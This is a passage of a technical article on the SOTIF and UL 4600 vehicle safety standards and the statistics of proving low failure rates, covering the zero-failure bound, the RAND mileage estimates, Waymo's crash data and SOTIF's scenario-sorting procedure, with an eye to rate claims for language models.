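# SOTIF and UL 4600 as answers to the limits of statistical proof, and their use for language-model rate claims

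## What the two standards cover and why they were written

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are safety standards for vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448 in its present form in 2022, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety organisation, published UL 4600 in 2020. Customers and regulators want to know before release how often a system will hurt someone, but the gravest harms are too rare to count in testing. A test fleet would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes. To address this problem, ISO 21448 guides the engineering work that finds and reduces such dangers, and UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a written argument that the resulting system is safe enough. Developers of language models face much the same problem when they state that a deployed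 model misbehaves in at most one session in so many thousand.

### Basic terms

A rate claim is a statement that a given behaviour or harm occurs at most so often per unit of use, with a stated confidence. Suppose that a company runs driverless taxis in one city and states, with 95% confidence, that its cars injure someone at most once per million miles. Miles are then its measure of exposure, the amount of use over which one counts the rate. The company could as well count hours or trips. (In ISO's vehicle standards "exposure" means something different: being in a situation in which harm is possible.)

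The claim must also state the driving conditions it covers, because a million miles on quiet suburban roads carry different dangers from a million miles past school gates. ISO (2022) uses the term operational design domain for the specific conditions in which a driving system is supposed to work. For the taxis, these might be the mapped streets of the city, speeds below 40 miles an hour and no snow. The injury rate applies only within that domain.

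Within the domain, the taxis encounter scenarios, which are sequences of situations over time, linked by actions and events. For example, a taxi approaches a parked van, a child steps out from behind it, and the taxi brakes. If the taxi hits the child, the injury is the harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so a company that only counts collisions, without separating scraped bumpers from deaths, has not measured risk. Even if the company programs the taxis to slow down beside parked vans, a child will occasionally run out too late for the taxi to stop. The risk that remains after such measures is called residual risk.

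A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The taxi company's safety case might start from the claim that the cars are safe enough to carry passengers in this city. Narrower claims would support it, such as that the cars detect pedestrians at night, each backed by its own test results, simulations or road records. A claim about the injury rate could be one of these.

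### Danger without a fault

Car makers already had a safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It addresses random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that corrupts a value, and systematic failures, such as a programming error that produces the wrong braking force. ISO points out in the newer SOTIF standard that this approach assumes the function is safe as long as the system does what its designers intended.

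The assumption no longer holds once a car has to interpret its surroundings. In one of ISO's examples, a car is on a highway when its automatic emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Every chip may be working and the software may match its design, but the system is not accurate enough to tell that sign from a car.

ISO calls such a weakness a functional insufficiency, and it takes two forms. The first is a gap in the specification, as when engineers never listed an uncommon road sign among the things the car must handle. The second is a performance limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can have no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In the braking example, the triggering condition is whatever leads the system to misread the sign. The vehicle then behaves hazardously, in this case by braking on an open road. Someone gets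 hurt only if the scenario also contains a person whom the braking can endanger, such as the driver of a car close behind, and the people involved fail to bring the situation under control.

Distinguishing hazardous behaviour from the harm it can cause helps developers support rate claims. Needless braking is far more common than collisions caused by it, so a developer can count instances of needless braking in a test much too short to show such a collision. To infer a collision rate from that count, the developer must also assume how often needless braking leads to a collision.

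Some harms require several weaknesses at once. ISO describes a highway assistant that steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching the road, with a camera to check that the driver does. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a condition in which the camera misses the inattention, and a condition in which the car takes a wrong path. Multiplying the three frequencies is valid only if they are independent. Low sun might blind the camera and the road sensors together, in which case the product could make the risk look smaller than it is.

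### Scope and history of ISO 21448

"Safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, is ISO's name for the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts", a definition that sets no numerical limit. The standard applies to functions that need a correct picture of the situation and get it from complex sensors and algorithms. It covers driving automation from level 1, where the system helps a driver with steering or speed, to level 5, where it does all the driving everywhere. ISO describes functional insufficiencies as particularly relevant to machine learning.

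Work under the standard begins with specification and hazard analysis. Engineers then look for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, change the design, and test it, both in scenarios they know and for ones they have not thought of. ISO divides all scenarios into four areas for this purpose. After release, the developer watches for problems in the field.

SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while the highway assistant is steering or switching on a highway function in town. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use, which ISO calls feature abuse. It also excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, dangers from the technology itself (such as a laser sensor's beam injuring an eye), and existing systems with well-trusted test methods, such as airbags. A developer who keeps to this scope gets a failure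 rate for normal and careless use, but not for deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

Work on ISO 21448 began in 2016. ISO published the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), in January of that year as a publicly available specification, which it can issue sooner than a full standard. ISO intended it mainly for emergency braking and for driver assistance at levels 1 and 2. In the full standard, published in June 2022, ISO extended the scope to all levels of automation, reworked the definitions and added a clause on what developers must do once customers are using the function.

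ISO is revising the SOTIF standard. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the revision to 14 October 2025 in *Road vehicles*. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* entered the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026. The 2022 edition applies until ISO replaces it.

### UL 4600 and the judging of safety cases

The idea for UL 4600 came out of a UL event on 26 April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that Mike Wagner, head of the safety company Edge Case Research, gave a talk there on the state of automated driving, and that Deborah Prince, a standards manager at UL, began discussing a standard with him afterwards. A panel of 31 experts, including people from car makers, an insurer, universities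 and the US Department of Transportation, approved the text after hundreds of comments. UL published it on 1 April 2020.

A second edition followed in March 2022. The third edition added driverless trucks in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In June 2026, the American National Standards Institute's online shop still listed that edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), as the most recent.

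Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told Mobility Engineering, "We're standardizing the safety case." Most of the first edition's 281 pages list things a developer might overlook, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads on fresh black asphalt. Developers may use any sensors and software. UL sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. Koopman takes "acceptably safe" to mean a loss rate that is acceptably low but above zero, and the developer has to propose and defend the figure.

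ISO 21448 does not supply the figure either. Its example targets use letters in place of numbers, such as one accident per X kilometres or no hazardous behaviour in a test run of Y hours. ISO describes the standard as a "general argument framework" as well as guidance, so its role overlaps somewhat with that of UL 4600. UL allows but does not require developers using UL 4600 to conform also to ISO 26262 and the 2019 version of ISO 21448. A company can use ISO's activities to produce the evidence and UL's criteria to check the argument built on it.

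The two standards differ in scope, which affects what a rate covers. UL 4600 is for vehicles that drive without human supervision, whereas much of ISO 21448 concerns systems with a driver at the wheel. UL 4600 also includes in the assessment any infrastructure, services and support processes that safety depends on, so a taxi fleet's safety case would cover its maintenance depot as well as the taxis. It covers foreseeable abuse and physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but requires little on information security beyond a plan. UL 4600 describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, so even full conformity would not prove that a stated rate is true.

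### Legal standing

Both standards are voluntary. Binding rules for automated driving have developed alongside them, at first for limited uses. UN Regulation 157 took effect in January 2021, and Highways News described it as the first binding international regulation for level 3 automation. It covers lane-keeping systems that control a passenger car but can require the driver to intervene at any moment. In 2022, Germany added a national ordinance, the AFGBV, for driverless vehicles in approved operating areas.

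The UN's forum for vehicle rules went much further on 24 June 2026, when it adopted global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as "built around a safety-case approach". Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, prove that their test methods are credible and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft did not prescribe a single bright-line measure of performance. To show that its system matches a competent human, a manufacturer still needs some estimate of how often the system causes harm. A safety case can use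 that estimate as evidence, but it does not make rare events easier to count.

The forum adopted the same rules twice, under two treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. A 1998 agreement, the only one of the two that binds the United States, Canada and China, has no such mutual recognition. The 1998 version now exists as Global Technical Regulation No. 26, but the 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, had not yet taken effect in late 2026. United Nations (2026), a formal notice of 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, although UN News had reported that it would do so within about a month of the vote. GlobalAutoRegs'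 *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) summarises a guidance document for both versions, which went to the forum's November session and covers the structure of the safety case, among other things.

A US transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for driverless trucks. A House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026, but the full House had yet to vote, despite the title of Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would then certify their own trucks, using claims, arguments and evidence to show what Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* quotes as "an equivalent or greater level of safety" compared with a truck driven by a human. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks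 a fed framework* stressed that nothing would change on the road until the department had written its standard.

UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, presents the standard as a tool for building this kind of safety case and reports that the trucking company Gatik already bases its own on it. The bill's prospects are poor. It had apparently not become law by early November 2026, when Steve Davis of the advocacy group Transportation for America argued in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (2026) that the next Congress should not even use it as a starting point. The federal road-safety agency NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and lists the safety case as a possible chapter. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

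## Calculating what a test without failures can show

If the driverless taxi company drives a million test miles and injures nobody, the result only weakly supports its claim of at most one injury per million miles. A fleet that injured someone once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of completing a million miles without an injury. The company needs to drive more miles without an injury before it can rule out luck.

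### The zero-failure bound

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events when the events are independent and happen at a constant average rate. Write λ for the failure rate per mile and n for the number of miles. The expected number of failures is λn, and the probability of seeing exactly k failures is:

P(k) = (λn)^k × e^(−λn) / k!

If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). At a rate of one failure per million miles, a million-mile test has a probability of e^(−1), or about 37%, of showing no failures.

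To claim with confidence C that the rate is at most λ, the company must drive far enough that a system with rate λ would pass without a failure with probability 1 − C. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives:

n = −ln(1 − C) / λ

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the required exposure is about 3.0 divided by the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The zero-failure bound is the highest failure rate still consistent, at the chosen confidence, with a test that had no failures. At 95% confidence, it is about 3.0 divided by the exposure. The taxi company's million miles without an injury therefore support a claim of at most three injuries per million miles. The company needs three million injury-free miles to support its original claim. The formula also works for hours, trips or chatbot sessions.

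| Claimed maximum rate | Exposure with no failures, 95% confidence | Exposure with one failure, 95% confidence | Exposure with no failures, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 46,100 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.74 million | 4.61 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 474 million | 461 million |

The column for one failure comes from adding the probabilities of zero failures and one failure. If m = λn, the sum is e^(−m) × (1 + m), which falls to 5% when m is about 4.74. A test with one failure therefore has to be more than 50% longer than a test with none to support the same claim.

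The company has to choose between the two designs before it starts. If it plans for three million clean miles, injures someone, and then extends the test to 4.74 million, it has given itself two chances to pass. A fleet with a true rate of exactly one per million would pass 7.6% of the time under that rule, rather than the intended 5%.

Systems that are safer than claimed still often fail these tests. A fleet whose true injury rate is half the claimed maximum has only a 22% chance of passing the zero-failure test. If the true rate is a tenth of the maximum, the chance rises to 74%, or to 92% if the test allows one failure. To be fairly sure of passing, a developer needs a system much safer than the claim, or a longer test that allows more failures.

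The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this length would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

### Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than this, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate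 trial, so their formula differs slightly from the Poisson one, but the two give almost the same answer at such low rates.

They then assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. It would cover about 22 million miles a year and take 12.5 years to finish the test. No fleet they knew of was that large. Google's had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

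Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far longer. Suppose that their true death rate is 20% below the human one, at 0.872 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock used this formula:

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

Here λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the cars' rate. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for 95% confidence and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. The test needs about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet more than 500 years. Leaving out the second z value cuts this to 5 billion miles and about 225 years, but the test then has only a 50% chance of detecting a real improvement.

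The difference between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so small improvements are especially hard to show. Showing that cars are 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. Just measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles.

The figures all follow from the stated formulas, apart from rounding. Using deaths as the unit is debatable, because a single crash can kill several people and deaths are therefore not independent events. Fatal crashes would be a better unit, but switching to them makes little difference. The US rate for 2015 was about 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which raises the 275 million miles to about 291 million.

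More frequent harms take fewer miles to test. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the zero-failure test takes 3.9 million miles, or two months for the 100 cars. Showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate would still take 161 million miles and more than seven years. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for uncertainty in the human rate would add miles.

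They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" and recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies. They expected some uncertainty to remain even with these methods.

### The same limit in earlier software

Software engineers had run into this problem more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, argued that statistical methods could not establish the reliability of life-critical software because doing so would take an impractical amount of testing. They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become less frequent as programmers fix bugs, and found that these models would still require too much testing.

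Fault-tolerant software did not solve the problem either. It relies on separate teams writing several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote one that fails. As with the highway assistant's camera and road sensors, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, and versions written by different teams may fail on the same difficult input.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), of City University in London, reached a similar view in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They started from requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as they later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Under the zero-failure bound, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on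 a thousand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed that such requirements were often near or beyond the state of the art, and that demonstrating them was more often the obstacle than meeting them.

The difficulty remained in later guidance. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) called a sound demonstration of very high dependability "still impossible before operation of the software".

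At 25 miles an hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the rate that prompted Littlewood and Strigini's paper. A large taxi fleet can therefore accumulate a relevant amount of driving within a few years, though most of it will come after the fleet has begun carrying passengers.

### What the calculation assumes

The bound depends on a constant failure rate, independent failures, representative use and an unchanged system. Real tests strain all of these assumptions.

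A car's failure rate can change with the season, the time of day and the wear on its sensors. A test without failures, spread over a year, can bound the average rate for that year, but the rate on icy January nights may be far higher, and the test may include few such nights.

Independence is doubtful because every car in a fleet runs the same software and may use the same map. One wrong map entry could send ten taxis the wrong way down the same street within an hour. If failures always came in groups of ten, a fleet with the same average failure rate would have only a tenth as many separate episodes, so it would be much more likely to complete a test without failures by luck. The company would need ten times the miles to support the same claim.

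Where the company drives also matters. US interstate highways carry about a quarter of all driving but only about an eighth of fatal crashes, so a developer could build a long record there without meeting many of the hazards of city streets. Suppose a company drives three million miles without a failure, 300,000 of them in cities, and then opens a city taxi service. The total suggests at most one failure per million miles, but the city miles alone support only the weaker claim of at most one per 100,000.

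Software updates are the biggest problem because, strictly, miles count only for the version that drove them, so each new version starts from zero. If Kalra and Paddock's 100-car fleet received an update every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. Even without a death, those miles would show only that the version's death rate is at most 164 per 100 million miles, about 150 times the human rate.

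A developer can combine the miles driven by successive software versions only if it can argue that no update made the system more dangerous. An update that improves braking beside parked vans could introduce a mistake at roundabouts. The alternative is to freeze the software for the length of the test, which for 275 million miles would leave known defects in place for more than a decade.

The count must also be complete. If the company notices only half of its failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. Few injuries go unnoticed, but a company could easily miss an unnecessary swerve that hurts nobody.

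### Getting more from fewer miles

The arithmetic in the RAND argument is correct. Some critics have called the argument statistically mistaken, but their objection is to using deaths as the main measure. A car that rarely has minor crashes will probably have few fatal ones, so minor crashes, which are more frequent, give information about deaths long before a test reaches 275 million miles.

A relationship between minor and fatal crashes is plausible, but its strength for self-driving cars is unknown. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death. A self-driving car could avoid nearly all low-speed collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. The developer needs separate evidence for the ratio of minor to fatal crashes, as for the ratio of needless braking to collisions.

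The critics also point out that a fleet can improve after each failure. The developer can correct the defect in every car at once, or ground the fleet if the estimated rate becomes too high. Recalling a faulty bicycle or medicine is much slower. Both are good reasons to expect less harm after release than a fixed failure rate would imply. But they do not give a lower bound before release, and the developer still has to show that the correction worked.

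Strigini and other researchers at City, University of London, have approached the shortage of miles differently, using conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers usually begin a road test with design analyses, simulations and the results of earlier tests, which may justify some confidence that the car is safe. The method is used to work out how much a period of failure-free driving adds to that confidence.

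An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the test. Engineers can seldom justify that much detail. The conservative method requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no higher than ε". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least favourable conclusion.

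Suppose that the company wants to show that the rate is at most λ, and that it already has confidence θ in a stricter rate, ε. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly ε, with probability θ, or only just above λ, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n miles without a failure, the probability that the rate is at most λ is then:

θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−λn))

In this example, λ is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of it. Engineers who begin with 90% confidence that the system's death rate is no higher than ε reach 95% confidence that it is no higher than λ after about 76 million death-free miles, a little over a quarter of the RAND figure. If they begin with 50% confidence in ε, they need about 300 million, slightly more than the RAND figure. If their initial confidence is only in λ and not in any stricter rate, the driving does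 not increase it in the worst case, because a system at the limit and one just beyond it would produce nearly identical records.

The saving therefore depends on the evidence for the initial 90% confidence. A new developer would find it hard to justify that much confidence that its car is ten times safer than human drivers. The method is more useful for a developer with a long record on an earlier version and good reasons to think that the new one is no worse. The developer must state those reasons and put a number on them, whereas adding up the miles of all versions leaves unstated the assumption that the new one is no worse.

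### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo now has far more driving data than Kalra and Paddock thought a test fleet could collect. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles through March 2026 and 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

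The newest figures on Waymo's safety data page run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports that the reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries has reached 95%, or 55 fewer crashes than its human benchmark. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

Chance does not easily explain the gap, even with only three crashes. The 95% Poisson interval for that count runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 crashes would be some 85% below the benchmark. Errors in the data could matter more than chance. Waymo relies on police reports to identify these crashes and lists the severity as unknown when it cannot get a report in time. Because the count is so small, one or two missing cases would change the rate noticeably.

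Waymo's record is consistent with the RAND calculation. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a zero-failure test against that rate would take only about 14 million miles. Deaths are much rarer. At the national average, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven. Waymo includes deaths in its broader injury categories but does not yet compare fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Readers therefore cannot treat its mileage as a death-free test, and even a death-free record of that length would fall just short of the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

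They also cannot safely infer the death rate from the injury rate. By Waymo's figures, about 1 in 60 of its injury crashes is serious or fatal, compared with about 1 in 18 for the human benchmark. Some of the gap may come from differences in how fully people and companies report minor injuries. The gap currently favours Waymo, but it shows that a ratio taken from human driving may not apply to a machine.

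The benchmark requires judgement. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive and raises the human injury figure because many crashes go unreported, but it lacks the data to adjust for time of day. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, has also compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The researchers found 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82% for its longer record.

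The overall crash rate was 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and, on a small sample, 4% higher in Austin. The study was not wholly independent, since Waymo supplied the mileage. Federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, and other operators do not volunteer their mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. IIHS considers the current system too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

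Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times article, reports similar reservations among outside analysts, who noted that severe crashes are few and that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Critics wanted more evaluation independent of Waymo. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute was more positive. In a comment that Waymo published, she said the company now drives enough to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers, and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions.

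Most of Waymo's comparisons pool every software and hardware version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would leave too little data for each, and that researchers commonly pool versions when they study older safety features such as automatic braking. The pooled data can show whether the service as a whole has reduced crashes so far, but not that next month's software will have the same crash rate.

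Nobody could have used this record to decide whether to put the cars on the road in the first place. Passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bore whatever risk the cars posed while the miles accumulated, and if the cars had been more dangerous than human drivers, the evidence would have been injuries. Waymo decides whether to release each version based on other evidence, which it sets out in a safety case, and uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that process worked.

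## Sorting scenarios into known and unknown, safe and unsafe

Before release, much of a developer's evidence comes from studying particular situations, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van. ISO 21448 describes a procedure for finding the situations in which a car behaves dangerously, working out why, and deciding what to do about each one. The procedure is based on a model of how a weakness in the design can lead to an injury.

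### From a road sign to a collision

The emergency braking system might mistake a large road sign on the outside of a bend for a vehicle. The sign in that position is the triggering condition. It activates the functional insufficiency, and the detection software reports a vehicle that is not there. ISO calls a wrong result within one component an output insufficiency. The car then brakes needlessly, which is the hazardous behaviour, and this creates a hazard, the possibility of a collision from behind.

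If another car is following closely, the hazard and the scenario together make a hazardous event. The driver behind may still bring the event under control by braking or changing lanes in time.

Misuse can enter this chain at two points. Switching on a highway function in town can be a triggering condition, because the system may not detect stop signs. Falling asleep at the wheel is not a triggering condition, but it leaves the driver unable to bring a hazardous event under control.

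An error at the start of the chain often does not lead to a hazard. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, describe a camera system that misses the vehicle ahead in one frame because of sudden glare. The software that tracks objects between frames will very likely fill the gap. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, add that a car can make up for a moment without braking by braking harder afterwards. The danger usually comes from a pattern of errors, such as an obstacle that goes undetected for too long as the car approaches it. A detector's error rate per frame is therefore a poor guide to the rate of hazardous behaviour. A detector that misses one frame in a hundred will almost never miss twenty in a row if the misses are independent, but low sun can make it miss all twenty.

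The conditions that trigger a mistake can also make its consequences worse. ISO separates the probability of meeting a triggering condition from the probability of being in a scenario where harm is possible. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) notes that developers who use the second probability to argue that the risk is low must allow for any dependence between the two. Suppose the car brakes needlessly once per 100,000 miles and another car is close behind for 10% of its highway driving. Multiplying the two gives one hazardous event per million miles. But if the misleading signs that trigger the braking stand near busy junctions, where another car is close behind 40% of the time, the rate is four per million miles.

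### The missing definition of hazardous behaviour

Hazardous behaviour is central to the model, but ISO never defines it. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, found that the standard's explanations are circular. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by hazardous behaviour, and defines functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions by what they contribute to hazardous behaviour. The standard's diagrams show hazardous behaviour as the result of those insufficiencies and conditions and as a possible cause of a hazard, but this cannot define it, because each of those terms already depends on hazardous behaviour. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from such hazards, so Putze and colleagues conclude that the standard's main objective is not well defined either.

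Their repair starts from harm, which ISO can define without the other terms. They use the general definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, taken from ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide for people who write safety standards. They then define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. With those two changes, the existing definitions of insufficiency and triggering condition are no longer circular.

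Putze and colleagues also tie a hazardous event to a point in time, which makes such events easier to count. They replace a definition of exposure that ISO 21448 inherits from ISO 26262, because that definition refers to failure modes and a SOTIF problem can occur without a failure. They propose recognising the driving system as able to control a hazardous event, since a driverless car has no driver to react.

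Even the repaired definition does not specify how hard a car must brake before the braking counts. ISO's example has the car braking "at X g for Y seconds" and leaves the figures to the developer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest specifying a hazardous behaviour pattern, which defines how large a departure from the intended behaviour must be, and how it must unfold over time, to be dangerous in a given scenario. Suppose a car brakes needlessly 50 times in 100,000 test miles, but only five times hard enough and long enough to endanger a driver behind. The rate is one per 2,000 miles or one per 20,000, depending on the definition, so the definition has to be stated with the rate.

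### The four areas

ISO sorts each scenario relevant to the function's use into one of four areas, depending on whether the developer knows about it and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. ISO uses "hazardous" for what the table calls unsafe.

| Area | Scenarios | Example for the braking system | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known and safe | A stopped truck that the system detects reliably | Confirm that the car behaves safely |
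| 2 | Known and unsafe | A sign on a bend that engineers have seen the system mistake for a vehicle | Redesign or restrict the function until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 3 | Unknown and unsafe | A reflective banner on a bridge that would make the car brake, though nobody has thought of it | Search until the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 4 | Unknown and safe | An unusual trailer that nobody has considered but that the system would handle correctly | No separate aim; scenarios that testers find move to area 1 |

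A scenario can belong in area 2 without anyone having been hurt, because the sorting depends on behaviour. It also depends on the car, so the sign on the bend may be in area 2 for one manufacturer and in area 1 for another with a better camera. A developer can use another company's list of scenarios to decide what to test, but must work out for itself which ones are safe.

Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that developers must evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. ISO does not expect them to remove every scenario from areas 2 and 3. The 2019 edition was vaguer about when to stop searching area 3. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes that edition's aim of reducing unknown unsafe scenarios "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". A team could meet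 this aim and still leave an unacceptable risk. The 2022 edition ties the aim for area 3 to an acceptance criterion instead.

### The procedure from design to release

Work begins with a specification and design, under Clause 5 of the standard. Engineers describe what the function should do and where it should operate. They also consider the limits of its components and how to compensate for them.

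Under Clause 6, developers list the ways the vehicle could behave hazardously, without yet looking for causes. Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend taking each intended behaviour and asking what would happen if the car did not do it, did too little of it or did too much. For example, the car could fail to brake, brake too gently or brake too hard.

Engineers first exclude a behaviour from further work if every hazard it could create is either generally controllable or harmless (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). Needless emergency braking stays on the list because it can cause rear-end collisions that injure people and that drivers cannot generally avoid. The engineers then set acceptance criteria, numerical or not, for the remaining behaviours.

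Putze and colleagues criticise this screen. ISO 26262 grades severity, exposure and controllability, whereas ISO 21448 treats severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions at this stage and leaves out exposure, without giving a general reason. A behaviour can also count as "controllable in general" even if people sometimes lose control. A behaviour that occurs once per 1,000 miles and injures someone one time in 10,000 would cause one injury per 10 million miles, which might seem negligible. Ten such behaviours would cause one injury per million miles, which is the maximum rate the taxi company claims for all causes combined. A company making a rate claim should therefore record what it has screened out and estimate the total.

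Under Clause 7, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them, then decide whether the current design can be safe enough. ISO requires that the remaining risk be below the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A car with a low overall injury rate would not meet the second requirement if it regularly failed to detect people in wheelchairs.

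If the design is not good enough, the engineers change it under Clause 8. They can improve a sensor or algorithm, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or make misuse less likely. For the braking system, they might add a second sensor to confirm that an object is a vehicle. They then update the specification and return to Clause 5, because the revised system may have new hazards.

Once the design appears adequate, the engineers plan the tests and set the pass criteria under Clause 9. Under Clause 10, they test known scenarios, checking the vehicle's sensing, planning and control separately before testing the whole system. Under Clause 11, they look for unknown scenarios by methods such as long road tests. In a 2021 draft, ISO limited the titles of Clauses 10 and 11 to areas 2 and 3. The final titles refer to known and unknown scenarios in general, so Clause 10 also covers the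 scenarios in area 1, which the team believes to be safe.

Under Clause 12, the developer reviews all the results and argues for or against release. If the risk is unacceptable at any of these stages, the developer returns to Clause 8. After release, the developer may reopen the analysis in response to reports from the road.

A developer can follow all these steps without producing a rate. Putze and colleagues found that the mandatory requirements are few and abstract, and that Clauses 6, 7 and 9 all allow a purely qualitative risk assessment.

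### Ice falling from a truck

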